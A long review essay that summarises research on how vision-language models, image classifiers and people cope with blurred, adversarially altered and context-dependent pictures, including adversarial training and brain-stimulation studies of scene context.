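In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the pictures in twelve question-answering benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were gone. They gave the questions to three small open models and counted how many answers stayed the same at every step, leaving out any that changed and later changed back.

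The last column of this table shows those unchanged answers, averaged over the benchmarks. The other columns show accuracy over all 42,078 questions. All figures are percentages.

| | Sharp picture | Strongest blur | No picture | Answer never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0 | 37.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 28.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 54.7 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 48.1 |

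Under the strongest blur, the models did about as well as they did from the question alone, without seeing the picture. Many of them still gave the same answer as when the picture was sharp. The 7B Qwen model, asked what some cows were eating, answered "hay" at every level of blur, although the right answer was grain. As the blur increased, its explanations relied more on what cows usually eat and less on the picture.

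LLaVA lost the least accuracy, changed its answers least and was the least accurate on sharp pictures. These results suggest that it used the pictures less to begin with, although its small loss of accuracy would look like robustness in an ordinary test.

Zhou and colleagues attach some importance to the accuracy of the unchanged answers. On RePOPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the answers that never changed were still 93.3% correct. This is not very surprising, because an unchanged answer is exactly as correct as it was on the sharp picture, where nearly 93% of all answers were right. A model that answered "no" for every blurred picture would keep all its original "no" answers, most of them correct, and get most of the questions it had answered "yes" wrong. About half the answers on RePOPE did stay the same, and the models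 in the fog experiment did answer "no" to everything.

As Zhou and colleagues point out, an unchanged answer can also be justified, because a question about the kind of scene may not need fine detail. They also covered parts of the pictures instead of blurring them. With up to three quarters of the picture hidden, 48% to 65% of answers never changed. Many of those answers were probably justified, since a quarter of a sharp picture often contains what the question is about.

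### Predicting their own decline

A model that can't tell when a particular picture is too blurred might still be able to predict that it does badly on blurred pictures in general. Kim and Moon tested this kind of prediction in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), using 27 open models and 6 proprietary ones. Before a model answered any test questions, they showed it a few examples of one kind of task, such as counting objects or reading text, and asked how many of 100 such questions it would get right.

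The open models predicted they would score 84% on average, but they scored 72%. Of the 26 that gave usable predictions, 23 overestimated their scores. The strongest proprietary models underestimated theirs, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% on average and scored 87%. But its lowest prediction was for finding small details in large pictures, which was one of its best tasks, at 94%.

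The models' main difficulty was predicting which tasks would be hard. Given two kinds of task, the open models' predictions identified the harder one 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The average accuracy of the other models identified it 94% of the time, because most models struggle with the same things. The 52% depends somewhat on the examples in the prompt, and other sets of examples raised it to between 58% and 68%. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model whose predictions beat the other models' average, by 85% to 70%, but it was right only 49% of the time when asked directly which of two tasks it would do better on.

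Kim and Moon also showed the models degraded examples and asked them to predict their accuracy at each level of damage. Under blur, 24 of 25 open models predicted that their accuracy would fall, but 23 of them predicted too large a fall, often to zero. This may be partly because they were predicting how often they could answer from the picture, without counting lucky guesses. Guessing alone would get about a quarter of four-way questions right.

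For crowded pictures, by contrast, every open model underestimated how much accuracy it would lose as the number of objects to count increased, and 22 of the 27 predicted about the same accuracy with 21 to 50 objects as with three or fewer. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted the effects of blur, compression, noise and hidden parts much better than the open models did, but the open models' average accuracy loss was still a slightly better guide to these two models' results than their own predictions were.

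The models' predictions about blur were too pessimistic, yet models reported 90% confidence in a picture that showed only fog. Four of the five models in the fog experiment were also in this one, so a difference between models probably doesn't fully explain the contrast. A model can learn from text that blur makes pictures hard to read, but applying this to a particular picture is a separate skill, and the fog results suggest that small models mostly lack it.

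Kim and Moon found that the probabilities models gave their answers were a better indicator than the models' predictions of the tasks on which a model was unusually strong or weak compared with the others. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the open models' predictions averaged 0.12, while the probabilities from five answers per task averaged 0.26. With all the questions, GPT-6 Luna's answer probabilities scored 0.78 and its predictions scored −0.03.

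Fine-tuning three open models on their own past results removed most of their overconfidence about new kinds of task, but they still couldn't predict which of those tasks they would do badly on.

### How sure people are

People don't judge their own accuracy perfectly, so it would be unfair to expect these models to. When psychologists ask people to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer, people are typically overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described in 1977. The open models that were highly confident in thick fog show the same overconfidence on hard tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose confidence was lower than their high accuracy, look a little like people on easy tasks.

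The comparison is loose, because the fog, blur and self-prediction experiments didn't collect people's confidence ratings for the same pictures. The CIFAR-10H votes don't show confidence either, because each person only chose a label for each picture. A 60/40 split between cat and dog could come from 50 people who all hesitated, or from 30 who were sure they saw a cat and 20 who were sure they saw a dog. Both cases give the same soft label for training a classifier, but people noticed that the picture was unclear only in the first.

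## Deliberately altered pictures: experiments on networks and on people

An adversarial example keeps nearly all of the original picture's information, unlike a blurred or fogged picture. Changing each pixel by less than 2% of the brightness range can make an ordinary network label a cat "dog".

### Why tiny changes add up

Many ImageNet networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each number, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, then adds the results to get the cat score minus the dog score. Changing one number by 4/255 changes this sum by only about 0.000016.

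An attacker who knows the weights can lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one. All the small shifts then favour dog, and together they come to

$$150{,}528\times0.001\times\tfrac{4}{255}\approx2.4.$$

This divides the odds for cat by about 11, so a picture with odds of 5 to 1 for cat now has odds of about 2 to 1 for dog.

If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, most of the shifts cancel out. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

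$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times0.001\times\tfrac{4}{255}\approx0.006.$$

The random change shifts the odds by about 0.6%. The coordinated change alters each pixel by the same amount and also looks like faint noise, but it has almost 400 times the effect. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still be easy to attack.

Deep ReLU networks behave like a single weighted sum for small enough changes, so the arithmetic still roughly holds. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) lists this near-linearity among the early explanations for adversarial examples, along with the large number of inputs and overfitting.

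The arithmetic doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to changes people find meaningless, or why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another trained separately.

### Fragile patterns

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed one answer to both questions. Photographs of cats and dogs differ in faint regularities that people don't notice, and a network trained only for accuracy uses any regularity that helps. Different networks learn the same regularities because these are present in the photographs.

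To define such a pattern, let $y$ be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let $f(x)$ be the strength of some feature in picture $x$, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$, meaning that it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

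Suppose an outline feature averages 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.1. After the attack, it still averages at least 0.7 in the right direction. A faint texture feature might average 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, while the attacker can move it by 1.0. This feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but an attack can make it average 0.7 in the wrong direction.

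Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn from such patterns by building a training set that looks completely mislabelled to a person. They altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a wrong label, then replaced the correct label with that wrong one, so a picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

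With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every picture of one class got the same wrong label, such as "deer" for all the cats. A network that learned from the visible animals would label every cat in the test pictures "deer" and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned much from something other than the visible animals.

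### Objections to the fragile-pattern account

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features of the new class. Goh found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. The objection is weaker for the harder version, where the visible features mostly point to the wrong answer.

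In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed altered pictures that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on these pictures learned nothing useful, so the alterations must depend on quirks of the attacked network rather than on patterns in photographs. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, claiming only that fragile patterns are one reason altered pictures fool networks.

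Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two causes are. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. They counted an alteration as using a pattern in the data if it also changed the copies' answers, and as a bug if it changed only the original network's answer. Many of the smallest successful alterations were bugs, while larger ones mostly used fragile patterns.

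Bugs also turned out to be easy to disturb. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to altered pictures. Pictures from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's label 95% of the time. Pictures made to fool only one network kept it 4% of the time, and 86% of them went back to the correct label. A second look at a slightly shifted picture would therefore correct many bugs but few mistakes that come from fragile patterns. (An attacker who expects the second look can also allow for it.)

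Another part of the original evidence has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly resistant network, which suggested that the weakness lies largely in the data. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they cited this result but accepted that some network designs might not learn the fragile patterns at all. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes of up to 8/255, the network trained on the rebuilt pictures classified only 2.0% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network with full adversarial training (described below). The rebuilt pictures evidently still contained fragile patterns.

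Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful fragile patterns are. They trained networks on fragile or robust patterns in four ways, three of which, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, use no labels. They then measured how accurately the learned features could classify pictures, compared with features learned from ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy whichever way the network learned, while fragile ones kept only 31% in the worst case. Li and colleagues therefore regard fragile features as shortcuts tied to training with labels. This narrows the claim that fragile patterns are useful but does not refute it, because most classifiers are trained with labels.

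A newer explanation, from Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), starts from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space if they point 120 degrees apart, but raising one by 1 then lowers each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can therefore change a feature by changing many unrelated ones that overlap with it, which would explain why the alterations look like noise.

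The two accounts are compatible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to fragile features. It found that adversarial training makes a network drop exactly the fragile features in artificial data where the experimenters chose which features were fragile. With fewer features to store, the network has less overlap for an attacker to exploit.

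### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on altered pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its label and $L$ for the loss. The change $\delta$ may move each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, which is usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Training works through the formula from the inside out:

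1. Take a training picture, such as a cat.
2. Search for the allowed change that makes the network's loss as large as possible. This typically takes about ten small steps, each of which trims any pixel change that exceeds the limit.
3. Compute the loss on the altered picture, still with the label "cat".
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and go on to the next pictures.

The search for alterations has to start afresh every time because the network's weights keep changing, so an alteration that caused an error earlier in training may no longer do so. This search makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

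The simple weighted sum shows why adversarial training removes fragile patterns. Suppose one input is on average 0.01 above its midpoint in cat pictures and 0.01 below it in dog pictures. Ordinary training gives this input some weight because it helps a little. But an attacker who can change each input by up to 4/255, or about 0.016, can push the cat average below the midpoint and the dog average above it. In the worst case, any weight on that input then does more harm than good, so adversarial training pushes the weight towards zero. An input that differs by 0.05 keeps its weight, because the attacker cannot reverse a difference that large.

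### What the defence achieves and what it costs

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected results for 186 adversarially trained networks and compared them with undefended ones. The table gives average accuracies, in percent, for the three sets of tests that limit how much each pixel can change. The last column compares each network's accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

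| | Networks | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best undefended network correctly classifies 99.5% of unaltered pictures, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks average 77.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 13 percentage points below the best undefended network.

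Comparisons with the best undefended network somewhat exaggerate the loss of accuracy, because that network may also have a better design or more training data. The matched figures in the table are fairer, although for about half of the networks Bunzel could match only a similar design. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points and the other two losses hardly change.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow for such a small problem. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy on attacked pictures, the record at the time, by training a network on hundreds of millions of artificial pictures. They also trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the results to larger ones. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with more than $10^{21}$ for their record network.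 That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

The estimate extends a trend by almost nine powers of ten and assumes the training methods of 2024, so it is best read as a sign that scaling up those methods wouldn't be enough. It might not apply to better methods.

"Human performance" here means about 90% accuracy, which is surprisingly low. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. Their average accuracy was 90.5%, assuming that people would get the other 7,371 pictures right, so they classified about 64% of the 2,629 correctly. Some of those were probably hard even before the attack, since the CIFAR-10H votes show that people disagree about a few hundred of the unaltered pictures.

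But the attack had also changed what many of the pictures seemed to show. Using the answers of the three people and GPT-4, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 pictures no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A picture that started as a horse might now look like another animal to anyone, so it makes little sense to call the network's answer an error. Without the 727 pictures, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Three team members are a very small sample, but the result shows that limiting pixel changes doesn't guarantee that a tiny picture still shows the same thing.

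### Showing the alterations to people

Alterations computed for ordinary networks can also affect people, though much less. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people on three pairs of classes (cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage). They computed each alteration to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to the networks that imitates the blur of the human eye. The changes, of up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, were large enough to see. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds before a series of random patterns replaced it.

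They also removed pictures with large lawns from the cat and dog test. Nearly all of these pictures showed dogs, so people could have guessed "dog" from the grass alone.

Any visible change might make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the experimenters turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept its strength and general look but almost entirely removed its effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the upright version, most clearly for cats and dogs and for vegetables. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. The same kind of alteration fooled two other networks 57% to 89% of the time, although neither had been used to compute it.

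In another condition, both answers were wrong. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the class the picture had been altered towards more often than expected by chance, so the alteration biased their choices rather than just making the picture harder to recognise.

### What more time does

With unlimited time, people generally named the object in Elsayed's altered pictures correctly. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 new people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for altered pictures and 8.9% for the upside-down control, so a small effect remained. They note that such large changes may simply have hidden useful parts of the animal.

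They then looked for effects of much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 on the same scale. People saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, both versions might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards something else. Because both plainly show the same thing, people can't use that to choose between them, so even a weak influence from the alterations can be measured.

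Across three such experiments with almost 400 people each, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 53% to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. With changes of only 2, in the experiment that compared two wrong classes, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that hadn't helped to compute the alterations made it 85.3% of the time.

Choosing between two pictures of an omelette is also very different from mistaking an omelette for a cat. When people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16. The experiments show that people are slightly sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but these patterns don't normally determine what people see.

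Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked a different question, namely whether people can guess a network's wrong answer. Many of their pictures were abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". They reported that around 90% of people agreed with the network more often than chance in several experiments. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this counts how many people beat chance, not by how much. With 48 possible labels, matching the network on 2 pictures out of 48 was enough. They calculated the average agreement instead:

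| Task | Agreement with network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern: network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Pattern: network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Pattern: 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered handwritten digit: nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a small altered patch | 73.5% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues also showed that how often people agree with the network depends heavily on which wrong answers they can choose from. They asked people to choose among four labels for each of ten of the patterns. When the alternatives were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared an obvious feature of the pattern, such as an orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. People can often see why a pattern might fit the network's label, but the network chose that label over hundreds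 of others on evidence that people don't find convincing.

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why extra time protects people. The brain's feedback connections may correct the first impression, in which case networks might benefit from something similar. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable as networks, but to alterations nobody knows how to compute. Attackers usually work from a network's weights, and no one has the equivalent for a brain.

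Some evidence favours the second possibility. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed small alterations with adversarially trained networks instead of ordinary ones. The alterations strongly disrupted people's answers and could steer them towards a chosen category. An adversarially trained network has learned to ignore the faintest patterns, so an attacker has to make a more substantial change, which people are also more likely to see. Bartoldson and colleagues note that extra time may not help people with such pictures.

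### Are robust networks more human-like?

If alterations that fool robust networks also fool people, the two might use similar features. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a general link by comparing 118 networks' resistance to very small attacks, of at most 1/255, with their scores on 106 tests. Each test measured either how closely a network resembles human or animal vision or how well it handles difficult pictures.

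Networks' similarity to brain recordings and human behaviour was only weakly linked to their robustness. Similarity to brain recordings accounted for at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Similarity to human behaviour accounted for 7% under the weakest attack and had no reliable relation to robustness under stronger ones. The clearest exceptions were tests involving texture and shape, including those using pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Networks that classified these pictures by shape more often tended to be more robust.

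Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, designed a harder test for four robust ImageNet networks. They used an image-generating program to search for images to which two of the networks assigned different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels for a share of the 1,008 images, with no time limit.

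On images designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time. The majority answer of the other people who saw the same image predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' scores had to average 50%, because the two networks tested on each image always gave opposite answers, so a person who disagreed with one agreed with the other. But the similarity of the scores shows that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the rest. A network that classified as people do would have scored about 86% and pulled the others below 50%.

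Another 17 robust networks that were not used to make the images give a fairer estimate. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people more often than the less robust ones did.

Adversarial training may leave this gap because it controls a network's answers only for pictures very close to real photographs. It does not directly teach the network how to separate "lion" from "race car" in images less like photographs, many of which people label consistently.

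Reznik and colleagues didn't test any ordinary networks on the images, so their results don't show whether robust networks are closer to people than ordinary ones. They describe an earlier experiment, by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte in 2020, that did compare the two, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 classes. When a robust network and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people's classifications tended to match the robust network's.

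## How people recover an unclear object from its surroundings

Extra time may help people recognize altered pictures by letting feedback in the brain correct a mistaken first impression. Context is convenient for studying such corrections because an experimenter can keep an unclear object the same and change only its surroundings. Willems and Peelen (2021), in *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language*, give the example of a distant shape that people see as a boat on a lake but as a car on a road.

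### How much a scene helps

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, ran ten online experiments with 80 people each, totaling 64,000 trials. They used 2,259 everyday photographs containing objects from 55 categories. A box showed where the object would appear, and then the photograph came up, for 200 milliseconds in most experiments. Participants typed one word for the object, without a list to choose from. An answer counted as right if it matched any word that other people had given after studying the whole photograph with no time limit.

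The smallest objects were 16 to 32 pixels wide in a photograph of 1,024 by 1,280 pixels, or about as wide as a little finger at arm's length. The largest were about eight times as wide. When people saw only a tight rectangle around the object, they named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Seeing the full photograph raised accuracy to about 66% for the smallest objects, a 4.7-fold increase, and to about 74% for the largest, a 1.1-fold increase. People therefore named the smallest objects in the full photograph about as accurately as the largest objects without it. Context also matters most for the ideal observer when the object is unclear.

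Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of surrounding scene in steps, from none to 128 times the area of the object, and people's accuracy depended strongly on how much of it they saw.

Some of this gain probably comes from guessing. Someone who sees a keyboard and a screen can type "mouse" without making out the grey speck beside them. None of the ten experiments removed the object and kept the scene, so they can't show how many of the right answers people could have given without seeing the object.

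### What people use in the scene

A moderately blurred scene still helps people recognize an unclear object. Blurring everything except the object made no measurable difference up to σ = 8 pixels, but at σ = 32 the scene no longer helped. By the formula in the first section, stripes that repeat every 64 pixels keep about 73% of their contrast after a blur of σ = 8 and less than 1% after a blur of σ = 32. The useful part of the scene must therefore be fairly coarse. This makes sense because vision is always blurry away from the point a person is looking at.

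Blurring only the object impaired recognition more than blurring only the scene by the same amount, at least for the two middle sizes, even though it changed far fewer pixels.

The layout of the scene also matters. Zhang and colleagues cut photographs into a grid and shuffled all the pieces except the one containing the object. Accuracy fell with 16 or 64 pieces. It didn't change with four, probably because the object's piece still contained enough of the scene. This agrees with Biederman's 1972 finding, described in *Scene–object interactions in naturalistic vision* (Rutkowska, 2025), that people recognise objects more accurately in coherent scenes than in jumbled ones.

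The scene's colours and textures alone did not help. When the experimenters replaced the scene with a meaningless texture that kept its simple visual statistics, people did slightly worse than when they saw the object alone.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into different photographs. A scene that suited the object still helped people name small objects, though less than the original scene did. The researchers suggest this is because a pasted object may be the wrong size for its surroundings and its edges look unnatural. When the scene didn't suit the object, people were less accurate than when they saw the object alone.

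The suitable and unsuitable scenes both had unnatural edges, so the edges can't explain why accuracy was lower with the unsuitable ones. But they may explain part of the drop below the object-alone level. Clutter may also contribute, since even the meaningless textures lowered accuracy somewhat. The accuracy figures don't show how much of the drop comes from people being misled about what the object is and how much from the object being harder to pick out.

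### Better sight or better guesses

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a scene helps people see an object or only helps them guess what it is. The first experiments used line drawings and made people choose from a fixed set of answers, as Markov and Võ (2025) recount in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*. People did better when the object suited the scene, but later researchers criticised the method and had trouble repeating the result.

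Suppose a drawing of a kitchen appears so briefly that a participant recognises the room but not the object on the counter. Given a choice between a kettle and a fire hydrant, the participant will choose the kettle. This guess is right only when the drawing contains the kettle, so participants will score higher on objects that suit the scene, even though they saw those objects no more clearly. In 1998 Hollingworth and Henderson gave participants a choice between two objects that suited the scene equally well, such as a kettle and a toaster, and the advantage for suitable objects disappeared.

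An ideal observer would guess "kettle" too. Researchers disagree about how people use the scene. People might process the object and the scene separately and combine the two only when they decide on an answer, or the scene might change how they process the object.

The advantage returned when people named the object in their own words, but they could still have been guessing from the scene. Markov and Võ therefore asked about details that the scene doesn't reveal, such as how far open a laptop was or how full a glass was, and varied each in 20 steps. People may guess from a kitchen that an object is a glass, but not how full it is.

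In their later experiments, a scene appeared for 200 milliseconds, and then an object appeared on top of it for another 100. Flickering noise followed, and the participant turned a wheel to adjust a picture of the object until it matched what they had just seen. The scene either suited the object, didn't suit it, or, as a control, was a blend of a suitable scene and an unsuitable one. One control showed a bell pepper in front of a mixture of a kitchen and a bathroom.

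In the combined data from 116 people, errors were about 9% larger with unsuitable scenes than with the blend. People were typically off by about 3.4 steps, so the difference was roughly a third of a step. Suitable scenes gave no advantage over the blend, so despite the paper's title, the comparison between conditions shows only that unsuitable scenes increase errors.

Markov and Võ also asked people how well each object fitted its scene, and errors fell steadily as these ratings rose. They take this as a sign that context can help as well as hurt. But people gave the ratings after reporting what they had seen, so some may have given an object a low rating because they had barely seen it. Both effects were also tiny, with the type of scene explaining 0.2% of the variation in errors and the ratings 0.6%.

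The lack of benefit isn't very surprising, because the objects stood on a white background and were about as large as the largest ones in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The scene hardly helped people recognize those either. A small, blurred laptop would be a better test of whether the scene helps. The harm is harder to explain as a biased guess, because a bathroom doesn't suggest any particular angle for a laptop screen. An odd combination of object and scene could still cause harm by drawing attention away from the object's details.

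A conference abstract, *Object-selective cortex incorporates predictions from scene context to aid object recognition*, describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the positions of a large and a small object in a scene, so that their sizes either fitted their distances or didn't. People recognised the objects more easily when the sizes fitted, and most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the rest of the scene. The scene was the same in both versions, so knowing what kind of scene it was can't explain the difference.

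People also report that a blurred object looks sharper when the surrounding scene helps them recognize it. Brandman and Peelen (2023), in *Objects sharpen visual scene representations*, cite this as evidence that scenes sometimes change perception and not just decisions. Because these reports are themselves judgements, researchers have also looked for the effect in the brain.

### Brain activity at 300 milliseconds

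Functional MRI (fMRI) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) have both been useful here. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which show fairly precisely where in the brain activity occurs but develop slowly. MEG measures the weak magnetic fields that active brain cells produce. It can time activity to within milliseconds but gives only a rough location.

In 2017, Brandman and Peelen degraded photographs of objects until people could identify only 37% of them in a test with nine categories. When the same degraded objects appeared in their original scenes, people identified more than 70%.

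To find out how the scene changed the brain's response to an object, the researchers trained a simple classifier on brain activity instead of pictures. It learned to distinguish people's responses to clear pictures of animate things, such as animals, from their responses to clear pictures of inanimate things, such as cars. The researchers then tested it on responses to degraded objects. If context makes the brain's response to a degraded car more like its response to a clear one, the classifier should classify the car more accurately when it appears in its scene.

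The classifier did better when the object and scene appeared together, in a part of the visual system called the lateral occipital cortex, which responds more to objects than to scrambled pictures. The scene without the object gave the classifier no useful information. The improvement therefore depended on having both present, rather than on adding a little information from the scene to a little from the object.

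In MEG recordings, information about a degraded object in a scene peaked at 160 to 180 milliseconds after the picture appeared and again at 280 to 300. Only the later peak was higher with the scene than without it. According to Peelen's review *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context* (2025), the scene's effect also occurs when people have no need to attend to the object, so it doesn't seem to require special effort.

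Objects can also make an unclear scene clearer. In a 2023 experiment, Brandman and Peelen blurred 60 photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes and recorded MEG from 28 people. Adding a clear object made the brain's response to a blurred scene more like its response to a sharp one, about 320 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The same object alone on a plain grey background didn't have this effect. Participants only had to press a button when a picture appeared twice in a row, not decide whether a scene was indoors or outdoors, so it is hard to attribute the change to biased answers.

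Rutkowska also found that people recognised objects more slowly in mismatched scenes, and scenes more slowly when they contained mismatched objects. After Rutkowska accounted for people trading accuracy for speed, neither scenes nor objects were reliably recognised sooner. This counts against the idea that people always recognise the scene first and then use it to interpret the objects.

### Disrupting the brain at chosen moments

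Brain recordings can't show that the sharper response helps people recognise objects. A person might work out in some other way that the blur is a car and then imagine a car, which would also make the brain's response look more like its response to a clear picture of one.

In *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition*, Wischnewski and Peelen (2021) used transcranial magnetic stimulation to study how the brain uses context to recognize objects. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that disrupts activity in the tissue beneath it. If disrupting an area at a certain moment makes people worse at a task, the task must depend on that area at about that moment.

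They stimulated three areas in separate groups of 24 people:

- Early visual cortex, at the back of the brain, handles simple local features such as edges.
- The lateral occipital cortex is the object area from the recordings.
- The occipital place area responds mainly to scenes.

Each picture appeared for 33 milliseconds and showed one of eight kinds of object, such as a bird, a car or a train. The object was either clear on a grey background or pixelated in its scene, and nobody saw both versions of the same object. People identified 76% of the clear objects and 77% of the pixelated ones, so the scene made up almost exactly for the lost detail.

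On each trial the coil gave two pulses 40 milliseconds apart, in one of three periods after the picture appeared. The table lists the periods, in milliseconds, when stimulation lowered accuracy compared with stimulation of the same area in another period.

| | Clear object alone | Pixelated object in its scene |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 60–100 and 160–200 | 60–100 |
| Object area | 160–200 | 260–300, and to a lesser extent 160–200 |
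| Scene area | No effect | 160–200 |

People needed the scene area only when they had to rely on the scene. They then needed the object area about 100 milliseconds later, at the same time as the later peak in the MEG recordings. Wischnewski and Peelen conclude that scene information goes back to the object area and helps settle what the unclear object is. If the brain processed objects and scenes separately and combined the results only at the end, there would be no obvious reason for the object area to matter again so late. The scene information may travel indirectly, through other parts of the brain.

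The experimenters predicted this result before collecting the data, which makes it more convincing. They also predicted that early visual cortex would be needed a second time for objects in scenes, but found that it was needed again only for clear objects shown alone.

The researchers chose the participants for each group partly because stimulation of that area had worked on them in an earlier session. This probably makes the effects larger than in other people, but it doesn't obviously explain why the effects appear in one period and not another.

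A more serious problem is that the two kinds of picture differ in clarity as well as context, so the object area might be needed for longer simply because a pixelated object is hard to recognise. Wischnewski and Peelen couldn't use pixelated objects without scenes for comparison, because people recognise so few of them. The MEG experiment included that comparison, and the scene added information at the later peak, so the two experiments together are stronger evidence than either alone.

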